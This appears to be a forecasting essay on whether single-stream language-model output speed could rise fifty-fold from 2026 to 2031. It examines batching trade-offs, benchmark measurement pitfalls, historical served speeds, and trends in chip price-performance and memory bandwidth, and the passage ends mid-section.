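# Forecasting AI output speed: historical rates of computing efficiency and the case for a fifty-fold rise in five years

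## What output speed is and what a fifty-fold rise would require

A large language model produces text by repeatedly calculating which token, or small piece of text, should come next. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives in one stream. It determines how long a person waits for a finished answer and how long a program that relies on the model takes to complete a job with many steps. The forecast concerns whether output speed at a given model quality could rise fifty-fold between December 2026 and December 2031. The total output of a data centre and the price of a token change at different rates, so a forecast of output speed based on either can be wrong by a large factor.

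A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English it averages about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The ratio varies with the language and with how each model divides text, so two models with equal output speeds may deliver slightly different amounts of text. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden tokens before they begin the visible answer, and OpenAI bills these as output. A user may therefore wait for several thousand tokens before seeing a two-sentence reply.

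### From prompt to answer

To produce a token, a machine runs the text through the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes this loop and why its steps must run in order. The fiftieth token, for example, is part of the input for the fifty-first. A supplier with twice as many machines can serve twice as many users, but it cannot have two machines write different halves of the same answer at once. Extra chips speed up a single answer only if they shorten each forward pass.

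The whole prompt, the text that the user supplies, exists at the start, so the machine can process its tokens in parallel, in a phase called prefill. During prefill, the machine also stores intermediate results for every prompt token in the KV (key-value) cache, so each later forward pass has to process only the newest token. The model then writes its output one token at a time, in a phase called decoding.

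In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (weights) on Nvidia A100 chips. They found that arithmetic capacity limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its arithmetic units, limits decoding. In one test with answers fixed at 128 tokens, decoding took most of the time for short prompts, but reading the prompt took longer than writing the answer once the prompt exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

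That shift matters for the fifty-fold question because faster decoding does not shorten the wait before the first token. Benchmarks differ on whether output speed includes this wait. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tests whole machines under its *System Load Test (AA-SLT) Methodology*, which starts timing when the first token arrives. Since 3 November 2026, the company's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers the services that suppliers sell, has started timing when the request is sent.

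Suppose a service takes 2 seconds to read a prompt and then writes 1,000 tokens in 10 seconds. Its output speed is 100 tokens per second if only the writing time counts, and 83 if the initial wait is included. If decoding became fifty times faster and the wait stayed the same, the first figure would rise fifty-fold to 5,000, but the second would rise only about five and a half times, to about 455.

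### One machine, two batch sizes

Suppliers rarely devote a machine to one user. They group many streams and generate the next token for each in the same forward pass. The number of streams in the group is the batch size. A hypothetical machine that costs $36 an hour to run, or one cent a second, illustrates how batching affects the different measures.

| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 100 |
|---|---|---|
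| Time for one forward pass | 10 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Output speed for each user | 100 tokens per second | 50 tokens per second |
| Total throughput of the machine | 100 tokens per second | 5,000 tokens per second |
| Time to write 1,000 tokens for one user | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Machine cost per million tokens | $100 | $2 |

With the larger batch, total throughput (the tokens per second that the machine produces for all its users together) rises fifty-fold and the cost per token falls fifty-fold, but each user receives text at half the former speed. Someone who read only the bottom row would see a large improvement and miss that individual answers had slowed down.

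The hundred users add so little time because much of a decoding step is spent moving the model's weights out of memory, and the whole batch shares one transfer. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) therefore estimates decoding time by giving each step a base time for loading weights, which hardly changes with batch size until the arithmetic units reach capacity. It then adds terms that grow with the number of streams and the length of their texts, partly because the machine must also fetch a separate KV cache for each stream.

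The same pattern appears with more realistic numbers, but each user loses more speed. How To Scale Your Model calculates the best possible performance of a model with 13 billion parameters on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, assuming a compact KV cache. A single stream would run at about 240 tokens per second. With 64 streams, the machine would produce about 3,757 tokens per second in total, or 59 per stream. Total throughput would be about sixteen times higher, but each stream would lose three quarters of its speed. These are theoretical ceilings, but Wang and colleagues measured a similar pattern: as they enlarged the batch, total throughput rose by smaller and smaller amounts while each decoding step took longer.

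Factors other than batch size can also change total throughput or cost per token without changing output speed. If the supplier in the example buys a second identical machine, total throughput doubles, but output speed and cost per token stay the same. If the machine's hourly cost halves, cost per token falls, but output speed again stays the same. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips could have served between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025, depending on how much text each request contained. Adding chips could raise that total by any factor buyers could pay for without speeding up any individual stream.

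A supplier can also give up throughput for speed. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) considered 1,000 chips of a hypothetical 2027 design running a model of 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 copies of the model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is thirty times faster in the second case, but total throughput drops from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Dean assumed that the chips exchange data without delay, so the faster figure is optimistic. Still, the example shows that part of any rise in output speed may come from suppliers using existing hardware differently, at a higher cost per token, rather than from better technology.

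### Who would use the extra speed

For some years, human reading speed set the standard for output speed. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, 10 tokens per second was fast enough, which is more than the average reader needs. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put average silent reading in English at 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At three quarters of a word per token, that is between 5 and 6 tokens per second. Individuals vary widely. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) tested 94 Dutch speakers, and the fastest read 878 words per minute, or about 20 tokens per second at the English ratio, so even someone that fast would not need 5,000 tokens per second just to read a model's output.

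Demand for faster output comes from text that nobody reads as it appears, such as hidden reasoning and the output of agents, programs in which a model plans, calls tools, checks its own work and tries again. Andrew Ng observed in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference* that an agent may easily generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it shows its user anything. Decoding 200,000 tokens in a single stream takes more than five and a half hours at 10 tokens per second and under seven minutes at 500. In practice, a faster model saves less time than this, because agents also spend time waiting for tools and can split some jobs among several streams.

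The highest hopes for faster output are in research. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a mode that delivers its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second. The company wrote that its researchers had commonly started a batch of experiments at night and reviewed the results in the morning, and that with the faster mode they were beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. OpenAI was describing a product it sells, and it did not say how much of each round had been spent waiting for the model to generate text. Experiments also need computing time of their own. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine colleagues replaced by digital copies that think thirty times faster than a human. A key conclusion was that the computing power for experiments would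 probably become the bottleneck.

This literature also uses the number fifty to compare AI speed with human speed. Dean expected a leading company to run about a million copies of an AI system at fifty times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagined AI researchers fifty times faster than people, with a factor of three coming from working around the clock. A fifty-fold rise in output speed, however, means that AI systems in 2031 would produce output fifty times faster than those in 2026, and neither work forecasts this.

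### The growth rate behind the question

Growth compounds, so the yearly factor is the fifth root of fifty, which is 2.19. Output speed would have to grow by 119% every year for five years. Expressed as a doubling time, fifty-fold is 5.64 doublings, and 60 months divided by 5.64 gives one doubling every 10.6 months. (Dividing fifty by five is a tempting mistake. It suggests a tenfold rise each year, which would compound to 100,000-fold.)

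| Steady rate | Factor per year | Rise after five years | Time to reach fifty-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 1.41 | 5.7 times | 11.3 years |
| 49% a year | 1.49 | 7.3 times | 9.8 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.00 | 32 times | 5.6 years |
| Doubling every 10.6 months | 2.19 | 50 times | 5.0 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.00 | 243 times | 3.6 years |

Modest differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones over five years. Output speed would rise 32-fold if it doubled every year, which is well short of fifty-fold, but about 80-fold if it grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. It is hard to measure a past trend precisely enough to tell those two rates apart, and this alone is a reason to state the forecast as a probability.

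If output speed grew at a constant yearly rate, the gains would look modest for most of the five years, because more than half of the increase in tokens per second would come in the last twelve months. From an illustrative starting speed of 100 tokens per second, output would reach 219 in December 2027, 478 in December 2028, 1,046 in December 2029, 2,287 in December 2030 and 5,000 in December 2031. The time per token would fall from 10 milliseconds to 0.2 milliseconds.

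Actual progress may come in jumps, such as when a supplier moves a model to a new kind of chip, and gains from different sources multiply together. Dean assumed that price-performance, the computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, improves by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, which is about the range of the first two rows of the table. Over five years that compounds to a factor of between 5.4 and 7.6. Even if all of that gain turned into output speed, which the invented machine gives good reason to doubt, other improvements would have to supply a further factor of roughly seven to nine to reach a fifty-fold rise.

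## Stating the question and measuring the starting point

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol at two speeds that differ by more than a factor of ten, so the result of a fifty-fold rise depends on which speed is the starting point. Ultrafast, the paid fast tier, produces 750 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) puts it at up to 14 times the speed of the standard tier, which implies a standard speed of roughly 54 tokens per second. A fifty-fold rise would bring the standard tier to about 2,700 tokens per second and the fast tier to 37,500.

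Comparing the standard tier of 2026 with the fastest tier of 2031 would make the target much easier to reach. The fast tier is already 14 times as fast as the standard tier, so its speed would have to rise only 3.6-fold in five years.

| Comparison | Starting speed (tokens per second) | Speed needed in 2031 | Gain still needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tier with standard tier | 54 | 2,700 | 50-fold | 119% |
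| Standard tier in 2026 with fastest tier in 2031 | 54 | 2,700 | 3.6-fold | 29% |
| Fast tier with fast tier | 750 | 37,500 | 50-fold | 119% |

### Choices that change the answer

A forecaster can track the speed of one model or of models at a fixed level of quality. Tracking one model isolates the gains from chips and serving software, because the weights never change. But suppliers replace their leading models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 23 November Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page listed it as deprecated. A fixed-quality comparison uses models that reach the same score on the same tests, so it can continue after the original model is gone. It also captures the gains from smaller models that match larger ones.

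The forecast needs a fixed set of tests rather than a popular index, because indices get revised. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on its Intelligence Index on 1 September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published eight days later, gave both Fable 5.1 and Astra 53. On 4 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* showed Fable 5.1 at 49 and Astra at 57. The company had revised the index, so a forecast that required "the same index score" would mean something different each year.

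The question should include a price limit because suppliers can give up throughput for speed. Without one, a service that devotes a room full of chips to a single customer would count. The limit should be a fixed sum because prices change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1.

The longer the context, meaning the text the model has to take into account, the more of the wait comes from reading. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Epoch AI timed GPT-5.6 Sol on prompts of 50,000 to 850,000 tokens and fitted a curve to the delay before the first token, which gives about 2.4 seconds at 142,000 tokens and 18 seconds at 850,000. Writing 444 tokens at 54 per second takes 8.2 seconds, so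 the median request would take about 10.7 seconds. If writing became fifty times faster and reading did not, the total would fall to 2.6 seconds, a fourfold gain. Real agents wait less than this for the first token because they reuse stored results for most of their earlier text. Even so, a forecast based on long prompts and short replies is mostly about reading speed.

Output speed in tokens per second is also a different measure from the time to a correct answer. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote 89 tokens per second with its reasoning effort (how much it reasons before answering) set to high, and 91 on medium. But a 500-token answer took 158 seconds on high and 23 seconds on medium, according to the 4 November leaderboard. Models also differ in how many tokens they need. To reach the same index score in September, GPT-6 Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used about 78,000,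 so Astra would have finished much sooner at equal output speed.

### How measurements go wrong

A model's speed can change while the model stays the same. GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, produced about 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after launch but only about 1,200 later. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 slowed from about 6,000 to 3,000. The likely cause is load, since batch sizes grow as more people use a model. GPT-6 Astra sped up instead. Artificial Analysis listed it at 54 tokens per second at maximum effort in September and at 67 two months later. Someone who compared a busy month with a quiet one could report a 2.5-fold gain when nothing had improved. Over five years, that error would look like growth of 20% a year.

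Changes of method can create the same illusion. On 2 March 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced new prompts and raised the length used for its headline figure from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000. Its 3 November revision, which included the initial wait in output speed, also added agent tasks with many steps and counted failed requests as a speed of zero. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort measured 67 tokens per second under the old method on 4 November and 45 under the new one on 23 November. Most of that fall probably reflects the method. Independent trackers also use different methods. *How fast are LLMs in production?* describes one company's measurements of its own traffic, which include the time to connect and the initial wait. Anyone who combines figures from different methods into one series has to correct for the break or leave a gap.

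Token counts are also uncertain. Until November, Artificial Analysis counted every model's output with one tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. It now uses the counts that suppliers report. If a supplier adopted a tokeniser that divided the same text into 25% more tokens, its reported speed could rise by 25% even though the text arrived no faster.

Hidden reasoning can distort the figure far more. At maximum effort on the standard tier, GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 146 seconds to start writing, according to *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* (Dubach, 2026). If it then writes 500 tokens at 54 per second, the user receives them in 155 seconds, or 3.2 per second overall, even though the model was producing text at its normal rate throughout.

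Some fast services also run a different model from the one their name suggests. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. He also described a heavily quantised "Silicon Llama", which stores its parameters in 3 and 6 bits so that the hardware has less data to move. Quantisation can lower quality, so a fast copy needs its own quality test. A single service can also switch models between requests. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system passed requests with safety flags to older models, which wrote about 4% of the output.

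Speed even varies with the subject of the text. Many suppliers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one forward pass. This saves more time on predictable text, such as routine code, than on text the small model guesses badly. Speed also depends on the supplier. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Google* page listed Gemini 4 Argon at medium effort with the same score and cost per task on two of Google's platforms, but a task took 23.8 minutes on one and 31.6 minutes on the other.

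### A question that December 2031 can settle

The standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol is a quotient of two "up to" figures from the company that sells it. GPT-6 Astra makes a firmer reference, because Artificial Analysis measured its speed and published its test scores and price in the same month. Its speed in September, 54 tokens per second at maximum effort, happens to give the same target. One version of the forecast question would read:

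> In December 2031, will any service on general sale generate at least 2,700 tokens per second in a single stream? To count, the service must cost no more than $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in 2026 dollars, and the model it uses must score at least 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 69% on AutomationBench-AA and 31% on GDP.pdf.

The percentages are Astra's September 2026 scores on tests of computer work in a terminal, business workflows and reasoning over professional documents. The dollar figures are its prices. The following rules close the main loopholes.

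- **Prompt:** each request contains 10,000 tokens of varied material, and the tasks mix prose, code and analysis.
- **Timing:** the tester asks for answers of about 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to otherwise similar requests, then divides the extra tokens by the extra time. This removes the initial wait and defeats a service that holds text back and releases it in a burst.
- **Counting:** the tester runs the visible text through one public tokeniser, o200k_base, and ignores the supplier's count.
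- **Sampling:** the result is the median of requests at different hours over at least five days, from ordinary accounts that the supplier cannot recognise.
- **Same settings:** the model takes the quality tests and the speed test on the same service with the same reasoning effort, and uses no more than 27,000 output tokens per task on average.

The rule on accounts is there because a supplier that recognised a tester could put the tester's requests in small batches and show a speed that no ordinary customer receives. Artificial Analysis forbids this and compares its main account with independent ones. The limit on tokens stops a small model from reaching the required score through very long reasoning. Such a model would generate each token faster but take longer to answer.

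Two weaknesses remain. The tests may leak into training data before 2031, which would let a model match Astra's scores without matching its ability. A reserve of unpublished questions would help. The starting point is also slightly out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored two points above Astra on the November index and wrote at 94 tokens per second. From that speed, reaching 2,700 tokens per second would be a 29-fold rise, or growth of 96% a year. A full fifty-fold rise over the fastest comparable service of late 2026 would require a target of 4,700 tokens per second.

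### Served speeds since 2023

Two series record the speeds that customers received. One follows the best model at each date. Its earliest reading here is from April 2023, when GPT-4 wrote about 370 words per minute, or 8 tokens per second. For 2026, *Gemini Takes the Lead* and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, both from the education company DeepLearning.AI, give speeds for models that led the Intelligence Index at the time. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page and the November leaderboard supply the rest.

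| Date | Leading model | Output speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | GPT-4 | 8 |
| Mid-2023 | GPT-4 | 12 |
| From November 2023 | GPT-4-1106-preview | 50 at launch, 20 later |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 109 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 53 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 |
| 4 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 |

The yearly growth rate depends heavily on which early measurement is used as the start. From April 2023 to November 2026, the speed of the leading model rose about elevenfold, or 95% a year. Measured from the launch speed of GPT-4-1106-preview, it rose only 1.8-fold in three years, or 21% a year. Over five years, these rates would give rises of 28-fold and 2.6-fold, both short of fifty-fold. The leading model's speed also both rose and fell during 2026. Speeds differed widely between suppliers even at the same time. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2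 (Non-reasoning)* page, which republishes Artificial Analysis data, put GPT-5.2 at 64 tokens per second in March 2026, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

This series understates technical progress, because developers can use better hardware to run more capable models instead of faster ones. It does show the output speed that users of the best models get, which has been close to flat since late 2023.

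The newest models seem to fit the pattern, though the figures are limited. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon all appeared in November 2026, around the time that Artificial Analysis replaced tokens per second with minutes per task on its leaderboard. Minutes per task cannot be converted into output speed without the number of tokens per task, so the nearest comparable figures are their predecessors' speeds on 4 November: 54 to 70 tokens per second for Fable 5.1, 50 to 67 for GPT-6 Astra and 89 to 99 for Gemini 4 Carbon, depending on reasoning effort.

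Output speed has risen much faster at fixed quality. In *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, a talk about Artificial Analysis's data, Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025) sorted models into bands of equal measured intelligence and found that speed had risen in every band. Cameron recalled GPT-4 writing about 40 tokens per second in 2023 and reported that models of comparable intelligence exceeded 300 by mid-2025. That is a 7.5-fold rise in about two years, or 2.7-fold a year, compared with the 2.19-fold a year needed for a fifty-fold rise in five years.

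The weak point in the comparison is the starting figure of 40 tokens per second. GPT-4 ran at 8 to 12 tokens per second in timings from the first half of 2023, and only the November version launched at 50. The rise to 300 is therefore 25-fold to 37-fold from the early timings, but only sixfold from the November launch speed. The final figure is also uncertain, because the speaker did not name the service that delivered 300 tokens per second or the kind of chip it used.

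### The past test at GPT-4 quality

A better test is to take one model with a known release date and find the fastest later service that matches its capability. GPT-4-1106-preview has two usable baseline speeds, 50 tokens per second at launch and 20 later. It was released three years before the November 2026 leaderboard. If output speed grew by the same factor each year and reached fifty times the baseline in five years, it would reach 10.5 times the baseline in three.

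The two fastest entries on that leaderboard, Celeris-1 at 1,581 tokens per second and Mercury 2.5 at 1,178, have no Intelligence Index score there, so they cannot be used in a comparison at fixed quality. A usable alternative is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which we can be confident matches GPT-4 in reasoning. OpenAI reported at its release in August 2025 that it came close to o4-mini on core reasoning tests, and o4-mini ranked just behind the leading model in the list Hill-Smith and Cameron had shown that summer. The match is less certain for factual knowledge, where smaller models tend to be weaker. On the November 2026 index, gpt-oss-120b scored 4, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without reasoning scored 19 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 14.

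| Service in 2026 | Output speed (tokens per second) | Rise from 50 | Rise from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no reasoning | 172 | 3.4 times | 8.6 times |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 204 | 4.1 times | 10 times |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 428 | 8.6 times | 21 times |
| gpt-oss-120b, top service level | 2,000 | 40 times | 100 times |

The last row comes from a benchmark for which Artificial Analysis based its service levels on those already on the market. For gpt-oss-120b, the levels are 100, 250, 500 and 2,000 tokens per second. The same model's speed therefore varies twentyfold within a single year, and the choice of service affects speed more than three years of progress in the ordinary service.

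The 40-fold rise has two parts. Moving from GPT-4-1106-preview at launch to the ordinary service of gpt-oss-120b raised speed 4.1-fold, through a combination of a smaller model, newer chips and better software. Moving from that service to the top level, with the same model, raised it a further 9.8-fold. Suppliers reach such speeds largely by using specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol became up to 14 times as fast when OpenAI began serving it on Cerebras hardware. A supplier can make this switch only once, and after that the fast service speeds up only as fast as the specialised chips, software and models improve.

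Without the switch to a fast tier, speed rises 3.4 to 8.6 times from the launch baseline, short of the 10.5 times that the fifty-fold path requires. From the later baseline, it rises 8.6 to 21 times, a range that includes 10.5. The past record at GPT-4's quality therefore supports a fifty-fold rise only if the forecaster counts the switch or starts from the months when GPT-4 was slowest.

When the newer model reasons before it answers, users have gained less than the speeds in the table imply. On the November leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b at high effort took 13 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer because it first wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4-1106-preview, which answered directly, would have written 500 tokens in 10 seconds at its launch speed and 25 seconds at its later speed. At 2,000 tokens per second, gpt-oss-120b could write both its reasoning and its answer in 1.25 seconds.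 It would then deliver the answer 8 to 20 times faster than the older model, although it generates tokens 40 to 100 times faster.

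## How fast hardware has improved

Published rates of hardware progress range from doubling every four years to more than tripling every year. They differ mainly because some describe a single chip, some describe what a dollar buys, and the highest describe all the world's AI chips together. Only improvements that a single output stream can use count towards a fifty-fold rise in output speed.

### The long record

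Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. The slower pace would give a 5.7-fold rise in five years. Under a related pattern called Dennard scaling, which held for decades, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held, so engineers could double the count without using more power. After Dennard scaling ended around 2004, transistors kept shrinking, but heat stopped designers from raising clock speeds, so they used the extra transistors to build more cores that work in parallel.

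Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, traced the effect on ordinary processors using the SPEC benchmarks, an industry standard that tests machines on real programs. The speed score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and the rate score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time. Speed scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, while rate scores kept improving at their earlier pace until about 2015. Extra cores, like extra machines serving a language model, do little to speed up a task whose steps must run in order.

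Coyle and Hampton also estimated how fast computing became cheaper. Their tables label the results as percentages, but the figures are base-10 logarithms, so a printed decline of 25.4% a year means a dollar bought 80% more computing each year. Their converted results for integer arithmetic are as follows.

| Period | Yearly gain per dollar, many tasks at once | Yearly gain per dollar, one task |
|---|---|---|
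| 2000–2005 | 80% | 29% |
| 2005–2015 | 29% | 15% |
| 2015–2022 | 12% | 6% |

The last figure for a single task is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scores come mostly from high-end servers, so they may not represent all processors.

Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found in 2011 that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend known as Koomey's law. AI chips have improved more slowly, with a doubling time of 3.0 years for chips released between 2010 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Energy efficiency determines how much computing a data centre can do with a fixed power supply, so it affects total throughput and cost more directly than output speed.

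### Graphics chips before 2023

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first designed for video images and that perform many small calculations at once. Epoch AI assembled data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs commonly used in machine learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate came partly from laboratories choosing better chips, and preferred the estimate of about 2.5 years.

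Price-performance in the 470-chip dataset grew only about fourfold in five years. This contradicts the popular Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, which holds that GPU performance improves 25-fold every five years. At that rate, hardware alone would provide half of the required fifty-fold rise. Coyle and Hampton split the dataset at 2015 and found that growth slowed from about 39% a year before then to about 21% a year afterwards.

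The 2023 study covered 47 chips used in machine learning. Arithmetic performance doubled every 2.3 years and price-performance every 2.1 years, but memory bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years, with a range of three to five. Engineers call this gap the memory wall, because a chip that calculates faster than its memory can supply data is idle part of the time. At that rate, bandwidth would rise only 2.3-fold in five years. Since bandwidth limits decoding, a forecaster in 2023 had good reason to doubt that output speed would keep up with arithmetic.

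### The estimate from chip sales

In August 2026 Epoch AI's Venkat Somala published an estimate based on the chips that companies bought. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years.

For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the computing power of the chips sold and divided it by the total spent on them. The result is an average across 24 kinds of chip, weighted by spending. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, the main Nvidia chip of 2023, while Nvidia's newer GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. The average was close to the GB300's figure because buyers spent $32 billion on the GB300 and $1.6 billion on the TPU v6e.

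The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending went from a fifth in late 2024 to nearly four fifths a year later. In the final quarter of 2025, with that shift mostly complete, average price-performance rose 2%. A forecast based on 2025 alone would treat one change of generation as a permanent trend, while a forecast based only on data up to mid-2024 would miss that change.

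The 49% figure is the slope of a line fitted to twelve quarters. The first and last quarters alone imply only about 40% a year. The confidence interval probably also understates the uncertainty, because neighbouring quarters contain largely the same chips and the period includes only one complete change of generation. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years that is also 49% a year, which gives the figure some support, although part of the rise came from tensor cores, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, which the P100 lacked.

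Several limits of the method matter for output speed.

- **Peak specifications.** The estimate uses the maximum performance on each chip's data sheet. When Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, it estimated that they reached 65% of peak arithmetic and 30% of peak memory bandwidth. The second figure is low partly because it includes time the chips spent exchanging data.
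- **Purchase prices.** The prices cover the chip or module alone, so they leave out the rest of the server, the network, electricity and the building.
- **Different margins.** Google and Amazon chips enter at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. If buyers moved from Nvidia to Google, measured price-performance would jump even if no chip had improved.
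- **Missing suppliers.** The data exclude Groq and Cerebras, whose chips run some of the fastest services.

### Gains that run out

Much of the progress that chipmakers advertise has come from using fewer bits for each number. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers takes up less space than one for 32-bit numbers, so more fit on a chip. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, chips performed on average about 8 times as many operations per second in a 16-bit format on tensor cores as in the ordinary 32-bit format. The average was about 13 times for 8-bit formats and 18 times for 4-bit formats. An H100 ran 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers.

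Designers can halve the number of bits only a few times. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before each number is a single bit. Some large models already use 4-bit weights, including Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's capacity estimates. If a model could move from 4 bits to 2 without losing quality, it would need to fetch half as much weight data, which would at most double output speed. Spread over five years, that is a gain of 15% a year, which would then stop.

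The 49% estimate largely excludes such gains because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore counts the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations. This makes 49% a better guide to lasting progress than the headline numbers in product announcements, but a forecaster who expects models to use still narrower formats should add that gain separately, and only once.

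### Memory bandwidth since the H100

Memory bandwidth has grown much faster in recent Nvidia chips than the old doubling time would suggest. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second (TB/s) for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Wccftech, another technology news site, reports that this is 2.8 times Blackwell's, and that Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic for inference at five times Blackwell's speed and has twice its bandwidth between chips.

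| Generation | First sales | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth between chips | Peak arithmetic (quadrillion bit-operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 3.3 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 16 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 40 to 60 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 200 |
| Rise from H100 to Rubin | about four years | 6.7 times | 4 times | 13 times |

Memory bandwidth on the leading Nvidia chips has risen 61% a year, doubling about every year and a half, so the 4.1-year doubling time no longer holds for them. At that slower rate, a 2026 chip would have reached about 6.5 TB/s, which Blackwell had already passed in 2024. The memory wall remains, though, because arithmetic speed grew about twice as much as bandwidth over the same period.

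The comparison with the older trend is inexact because Epoch AI fitted that trend to 47 chips of many kinds, while the table follows one company's best product through only two generation changes. What counts as one chip has also changed. The H100 has one large piece of silicon, while Blackwell and Rubin each join two in one package, so part of the rise came from putting more silicon in each chip.

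Bandwidth has risen less per dollar than per chip because newer chips are more expensive. A GB300 has 3.8 times the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, measured in bit-operations, and 2.3 times as much per dollar. Its price must therefore be about 1.6 times as high, or roughly $42,000 against the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives for an H100 in 2025. Its bandwidth is 2.4 times as high, so bandwidth per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold. For a forecast with a fixed price limit, that figure is more relevant than the rise per chip.

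High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, also makes up a growing share of their cost. It accounted for 52% of component costs in early 2024 and 63% in Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026. Epoch AI also found that AI chips consumed more than 90% of the world's production of this memory in 2025, and that prices jumped in early 2026 because supply could not keep up with demand. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats the memory supply as the limit on how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Future chips could still have much more bandwidth, but if memory stays scarce, AI providers will have a stronger reason to share each chip among many users.

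Nvidia said in March 2025 that it planned to release a chip called Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. If major generations continue to arrive every two years, another would follow in 2030, in time for services to use it by December 2031.

### Why a growing fleet does not speed up a stream

The fastest growth rates are for the world's whole stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of the chips shipped has grown faster, by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, in a count that also excludes Groq and Cerebras. From rates like these, it projects that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size will grow about 3.4-fold a year.

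That projection keeps each user's minimum speed at 35 tokens per second, so all the growth goes into serving more streams.

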